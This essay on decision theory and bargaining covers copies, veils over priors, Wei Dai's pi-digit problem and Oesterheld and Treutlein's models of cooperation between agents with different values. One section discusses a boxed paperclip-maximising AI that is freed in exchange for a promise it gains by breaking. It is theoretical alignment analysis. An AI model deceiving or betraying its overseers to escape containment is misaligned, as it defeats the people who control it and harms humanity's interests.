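In the examples so far, every party has wanted more units for itself, but many parties that have to bargain want different kinds of things. Suppose one agent wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, and another wants as many staples as possible. If both run the same decision procedure and differ only in the goal they feed into it, we could treat the goal as part of the role, so that one copy has drawn "strong, wants paperclips" and the other "weak, wants staples".

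Agents' choices can be linked even when their goals differ. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld adapts a game of Douglas Hofstadter's in which 20 people who can't communicate each send in the letter C or D. Sending C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Each player cares only about her own bank balance, so there are 20 different goals. If a player treats the other letters as fixed, D is better by $5. But if all the players think alike, they will all send the same letter, so each gets $38 if they choose C and $5 if they choose D. Oesterheld argues that agents with different values can reach the same decision about whether to cooperate, and that this makes the idea useful, since agents with identical values have little to trade.

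The 20 players all have the same options, though. A strong copy had to average what it would get in the strong and weak roles, which it could do because its utility function was the same in both. An agent that might want either paperclips or staples would have a different utility function in each case, so it has no common scale for averaging them.

### From a merger to a veil over values

The online exchange in which a critic defended aggressive commitments behind the veil began with a list of five ways idealised agents could merge into one. Each proposal after the first addresses an objection to the previous one.

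The list starts with a merged agent that maximises a weighted sum of the original agents' utilities, with weights set by a bargaining rule. This wastes something if the agents have different beliefs. Suppose two agents own 20 units between them, one is 90 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow, and the other is 90 per cent sure that it won't. An equal split gives them 10 each. Both would rather give all 20 units to whoever turns out to be right, because each then expects 18. (The figures are a reconstruction.)

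The next proposal therefore lets the weights change over time, in favour of the agents that predicted the future more accurately. But it still misses some possible trades. A paperclip-maximiser may be in a universe where staples are easy to make and paperclips are hard. It would make staples there if staple-maximisers made paperclips in universes where paperclips were easy to make. It would get nothing in return in its own universe, so it has to be updateless to make the trade.

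In the third proposal, each agent also keeps the commitments that "logically earlier" versions of itself, meaning versions that had deduced less, would have made. This allows trade between universes, but it also restarts the commitment race, because each agent wants an earlier and earlier version of itself to have insisted on a good deal.

To prevent the race, the fourth proposal adds the commitments that the agents would have made behind a veil of ignorance that hides even their values. But if the veil hides everything about an agent, its commitments can depend only on its prior, and it is unclear what prior an agent without values or a position would have.

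The last proposal is to choose a prior for the purpose, which should be one that nobody could suspect of favouring a particular agent and that many kinds of agent can easily reason about. Such a prior would be a *Schelling point*, an option that people pick without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious. The proposer admits that this now describes a single ideal agent more than a group of them, and that no agent could carry out the calculation.

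### A prior for nobody in particular

Two copies can reason from the prior of the agent they were copied from, but an agent that has forgotten its values, beliefs and position has no such prior. Treating all possible agents as equally likely doesn't help much, because it leaves open whether a million identical paperclip-maximisers count once or a million times, and how much weight to give agents that could exist only in very strange universes.

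One reader of the five proposals couldn't see how choosing a widely acceptable prior answered the question of which prior the agent had. This objection seems right, because the last proposal replaces the question of what the agent believed with the question of which prior would be useful for agents to adopt. An agent may have good reasons to adopt a shared prior, but it will already have beliefs when it does so, and probably some idea of which candidate would suit it best.

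The critic in the exchange imagined that most minds might find five different priors natural. Agents would avoid ruinous conflict if they all used the same one, but each prior would leave some agents slightly better off and others slightly worse off. An agent might therefore commit very early to cooperating only under the prior that favours it, which would be rational if it expected the others to give way. The critic granted that agents are somewhat less likely to have this expectation than a more ordinary one, but concluded that the problem has no general solution in theory. Whether agents would converge on one prior depends on which agents actually exist.

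Two veils of ignorance can clash, as in this example (again a reconstruction). Two agents have 10 units to divide, and one already owns four times as much as the other. A prior that counts each agent once gives them 5 units each, while a prior that weights agents by what they own gives the richer one 8 and the poorer one 2. If each agent has bound itself to the prior that favors it, they demand 13 units in total and get nothing. Exact copies avoid this because they inherit the same prior.

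### When a fact of logic decided who is strong

Even if the agents agree on a prior, they have to decide how much of what they know to set aside. A lot can depend on this choice, as Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* shows. It imagines that Omega, a perfectly reliable being, has calculated the millionth digit of pi and used it to decide what kind of universe to make and who should control it.

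| Millionth digit of pi | Who gets control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| **Odd** | paperclip-maximiser | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples |
| **Even** | staple-maximiser | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

The paperclip-maximiser has checked the calculation and knows the digit is odd. A staple-maximiser then asks it to hand over control. The argument is that, before the paperclip-maximiser knew the digit, it would have agreed that whichever of them got control should give it to the other. That deal offered an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰, so it was ten billion times better.

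The coin in counterfactual mugging could have landed the other way, but the millionth digit of pi could not have been even, so the agent would be giving up its universe for the sake of a logically impossible world. Wei Dai asks whether an agent that should act as if it didn't know the millionth digit should also act as if it didn't know the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2. But if the staple-maximiser is wrong, perhaps the agent should also have refused the deal before it knew the digit, which seems just as odd.

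A commenter suggested that agents should coordinate by using everything they both know. Since both know the digit, their shared policy can ignore the impossible world, and the paperclip-maximiser keeps control. Wei Dai replied with a case in which the agent can rewrite itself and hears about the arrangement before it can calculate the digit. It would then apparently do best to become an agent that later hands over control. The commenter changed his mind several times and finally said he no longer knew the right decision. Wei Dai said he was in a similar state.

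*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* treats the problem as a counterfactual mugging with the digit in place of the coin. Someone who must write the decision procedure in advance, while the digit still seems equally likely to be odd or even, will probably want it to pay even if it later has a proof that it has lost. The reason, given in a comment under Wei Dai's post, is that deciding whether a successor will pay amounts to accepting or declining a bet. With the usual payoffs, the bet wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a series of attempts to solve a variant of the problem. Its author thought the last one seemed to work.

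Another participant in these discussions questioned whether the argument covers very simple facts. An agent that has always known that 1 + 1 = 2 could never have gained by betting on it, so even a causal agent would not have made a commitment about it. It therefore seems sensible to set aside only facts that the agent once didn't know. But this limit depends on how slowly the agent used to think, so two agents with different histories will put it in different places.

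The paperclip-maximiser doesn't need to treat the digit as a fair coin to hand over control. If it gives the even world a weight of *p*, handing over is worth *p* × 10²⁰ paperclips and keeping control is worth (1 − *p*) × 10¹⁰. Handing over is better when *p* is above about one in ten billion, though this threshold is a reconstruction. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether the impossible world should have any weight, rather than how much.

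The calculation assumes that the staple-maximiser would have handed over control in the even world. One commenter said he would give up control only if he were sure of that, and added that if the two agents shared an algorithm, the staple-maximiser wouldn't have to ask.

The puzzle matters because real differences in power rarely come from a coin toss. If one program beats another because its design is better, someone with enough time could have predicted this by studying the two programs. The stronger program can then argue that it could never have been the weaker one. An agent that sets aside only what it has observed, and keeps everything it could have calculated, will accept this excuse.

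Wei Dai's own practical example is two people who are building an AI together and must agree on its goals. They don't yet know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will serve each of them. They could fix the weight each person's goals get now, knowing it will probably look wrong later, or have the AI set the weights by a bargaining rule once it knows more. If they wait, the person whose goals turn out to be better placed under that rule will benefit.

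### How much the weak should count

A speculative essay, written partly as a joke, describes what would happen if very powerful agents carried out such mergers. The agents live in separate universes and can't contact each other, but they can calculate which others exist and what those others would agree to. They form a pact in which each member replaces its values with an average of all the members' values.

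The pact is modelled on a bargain between two AI systems that meet in space, one wanting paperclips and the other thumbtacks. Both agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves to pursue a mixture of the two goals, weighted 60 to 40. They avoid the losses of war and can use each resource for whichever product it suits better.

With weights of this kind, a weak member counts for little. But the essay suggests that the members might see the choice of weights as another counterfactual mugging and give the weak more weight, so that they would do better themselves if they were the weak ones. The pact would then maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, and selfish agents would arrive at something like utilitarian morality.

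Suppose one member controls 90 of 100 units of resources and another controls 10. Weighting by power leaves the split at 90/10, while a rule that treats both roles alike might make it 50/50. As with copies, the equal split looks better from behind the veil only if each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

Unlike copies, members with different goals also can't maximise total utility until someone decides how to compare paperclips with thumbtacks. Multiplying an agent's utility numbers by three leaves its preferences over gambles unchanged, but it can change which split has the largest total. If both members have square-root utility, tripling the thumbtack-maximiser's numbers changes that split from 50/50 to 10/90 in the thumbtack-maximiser's favour. (These figures are a reconstruction.)

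Oesterheld gives a counterexample to the essay's further claim that joining the pact is always better for an agent on purely selfish grounds. In it, a millionaire and a beggar want different things and give equal weight to each other's preferences. The millionaire spends half her fortune on the beggar's goals and gets very little in return, so she has no reason to take part. Oesterheld would instead choose weights that let everyone gain equally from the compromise, probably adjusted for the resources that each set of values brings to it. This is close to weighting by bargaining power.

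However, he does not think the weights should change with everything the agents learn. In his example, two agents will each get two buttons controlling a distant cake machine, and each can press only one. The first button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20 per cent more to the other agent. One agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. On day one, the agents know all this but not which flavour the machine makes. On day two, they learn that it makes vanilla. Their choices about how to compromise are perfectly linked throughout.

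The table shows how the strawberry-lover fares if the selfish button sends one unit of cake, a unit of strawberry is worth 2 to her, and a unit of vanilla is worth 1. (The payoffs are reconstructed from Oesterheld's description.)

| How the agents choose | If the machine makes strawberry | If it makes vanilla | Expected on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each sends cake to itself** | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
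| **They set weights after learning the flavour** | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| **They set weights on day one** | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

If the two agents set the weights on day one, before they know the cake's flavour, it is natural to weight both agents equally, which gives all the cake to whoever likes that flavour better. Both prefer this at that point. Once they learn that the cake is vanilla, the strawberry-lover would do better by ignoring the compromise, and new weights that doubled her utility would look fairer. Oesterheld concludes that agents should bind themselves to the original weights, and that it would be important to persuade others to become updateless before they learn this kind of information. He doubts that the weights would change much in practice, because hardly anyone could learn enough about the rest of a vast universe to know which compromise favoured them.

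The millionaire would be in the same position as the strawberry-lover if she and the beggar had set their weights before either knew who would be rich. Equal weights might then have appealed to both. Oesterheld's two examples lead to different advice because the millionaire already knows she is rich when she starts, while the cake-lovers don't yet know the flavour. The case for giving weight to the weak depends on which starting point we choose, as it does in Wei Dai's problem.

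### What the formal model proves

Treutlein put this kind of cooperation into a mathematical model that has no veil. It contains *n* agents in separate universes. Each has a type, which determines its values and what it can do. The agents share a common prior over types, but each knows its own. When each agent's contributions simply add up, an agent of type *t* expects

EUₜ = (what it produces for itself) + (n − 1) · Σ p(t′ | t) · u(t′, t)

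Here p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type *t* assigns to any other agent being of type *t′*, and u(t′, t) is what an agent of type *t′* produces for the values of type *t*.

If the agents choose independently, the only equilibrium is for each to pursue its own values in its own universe. Treutlein represents linked choices with the *dependency equilibrium*, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, the agents share beliefs about what everyone will do. Any act that has some probability under those beliefs must be at least as good for the agent as any alternative, given what each choice would indicate about what the others will do. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium.

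His main result is that an arrangement is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as independent choice would. The Nash bargaining solution qualifies if the agents take independent choice as the disagreement point. So agents with different values can cooperate consistently without causal contact and without forgetting what they value. But the theorem assumes that their choices could be linked in the right way and does not show that they are. It also allows so many arrangements that, as Treutlein acknowledges, it does little to narrow down what the agents should expect of each other.

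Linked agents may still have too little to trade. In one of his examples, there are two equally likely types. A cooperative act produces 2 for the values of each type, while a selfish act produces 3 for the agent's own type and nothing for the other. With only two agents, cooperation brings each 4 and selfishness 4.5, even if their choices match perfectly, because half the time the other agent already shares their values. With ten agents, cooperation brings 20 and selfishness 16.5. (The ten-agent figures are recalculated from his payoffs.)

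The gains also shrink quickly as the agents become more doubtful that others with different values exist. Suppose utility is the square root of the resources spent on a goal, and there are very many agents. If each agent thinks the other type is as common as its own, both can gain 41 per cent by cooperating. If each gives the other type a probability of a quarter, the gain falls to about 5 per cent, and at an eighth it is only 1 per cent. These percentages are a reconstruction from the model. As the probability falls, the agents become less willing to spend resources on the other type and also expect less in return.

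Weak parties may still benefit, because the agents needn't help each other in pairs. Oesterheld points out that an agent may have a reason to help someone who can do nothing for it, since its choice is linked to the choices of others who can help it, even though it can't help them. One agent may help a second, the second a third, and the third the first. But this covers only parties that reason in the same way. When Treutlein adds agents that don't, the effect on the others is the same as if those agents were less common. A type whose members never reason this way gets no weight.

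A party that contributes nothing is also not secure in the arrangement. Treutlein proves that when contributions are additive, there is always a division under which no group could make all its members better off by leaving. This result assumes that a group that leaves expects the remaining agents to choose the efficient response that helps it least. If the remaining agents would instead go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no stable division. Even when one exists, the other agents could leave out a party that contributes nothing and keep whatever they would have spent on it.

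### Parties with nothing to offer

One defender of logical decision theory argues that agents who follow it cooperate when doing so gets them more of what they want, not because they like cooperating. On this view, people misunderstand the theory when they expect such agents to be generous and hope that a powerful AI of this kind would leave humanity a few stars.

In his first example, a being puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another, and lets the agent take either or both. In the well-known version, Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000, so a logical agent leaves it. In his example nobody has predicted the agent's choice, so the agent takes both boxes. For the same reason, it would defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

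He then considers people who have a paperclip-maximising AI locked in a box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. The bargain can work only if their decision depends on whether this particular AI will keep its word. Suppose they understand it poorly and guess there is a 50 per cent chance that it will. They might release it because a quarter of the universe, on average, seems better than their other prospects. But they would have released a treacherous AI for the same reason, so the AI loses nothing by betraying them and gets twice as many paperclips. They could fix this by learning to read the AI's intentions reliably, but he thinks anyone able to do that could probably build an AI that was on their side from the start.

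The AI could also have a reason to spare people who can't affect it if other agents would judge it by how it treats those people. Suppose a tenth of the players it meets are rocks that always cooperate, and the rest cooperate only with agents that cooperate with them and with the rocks. With the payoffs of the twin's dilemma, cooperating with the rocks earns an average of $1,000,000, while exploiting them earns about $101,000. These averages are a reconstruction. The defender of the theory accepts that this is possible, but doubts that enough of the universe's wealth belongs to agents that would punish the exploitation of rocks.

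Updateless choice can give an agent a reason to set aside its position, but not its values. A copy that might have woken up weak would still have wanted units for itself, so it has a reason to care about that outcome. A supporter of the veil could reply that an AI might have been one of the people, but this gives a paperclip-maximiser no reason to produce what people want, because it values every possible world by the paperclips in it. To set aside its values too, it would need a further reason, such as Harsanyi's view that moral judgements should be impartial, or the usefulness of a prior that others also accept.

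Restraint between agents with different values doesn't always require them to set those values aside. (The following test is a reconstruction.) Let *s* be the probability, from an agent's prior, that it will be the strong party. Let *a* be what it gives up by holding back when strong, and *b* what it gains when weak if the other party holds back. Both are measured by the agent's own utility function. If its policy is linked to the other party's with probability *q*, holding back is the better policy when

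(1 − s) · q · b > s · a

The agent compares paperclips only with paperclips, so it doesn't need to assign a value to staples. In the earlier case where the strong party takes 3 units and destroys one, the threshold for *q* is still 2/3, whether or not the other party shares the agent's values. In Wei Dai's problem, *b* is ten billion times *a*, so a link only slightly stronger than one in ten billion is enough.

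The same test shows when a stranger has no protection. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of being strong will hold back only if *b* is more than nine times *a*, even with a perfect link. If the agent was certain from the start to be strong, or if its decisions aren't linked to what the other party would do in its place, the left-hand side is zero and the agent will take whatever it can use.
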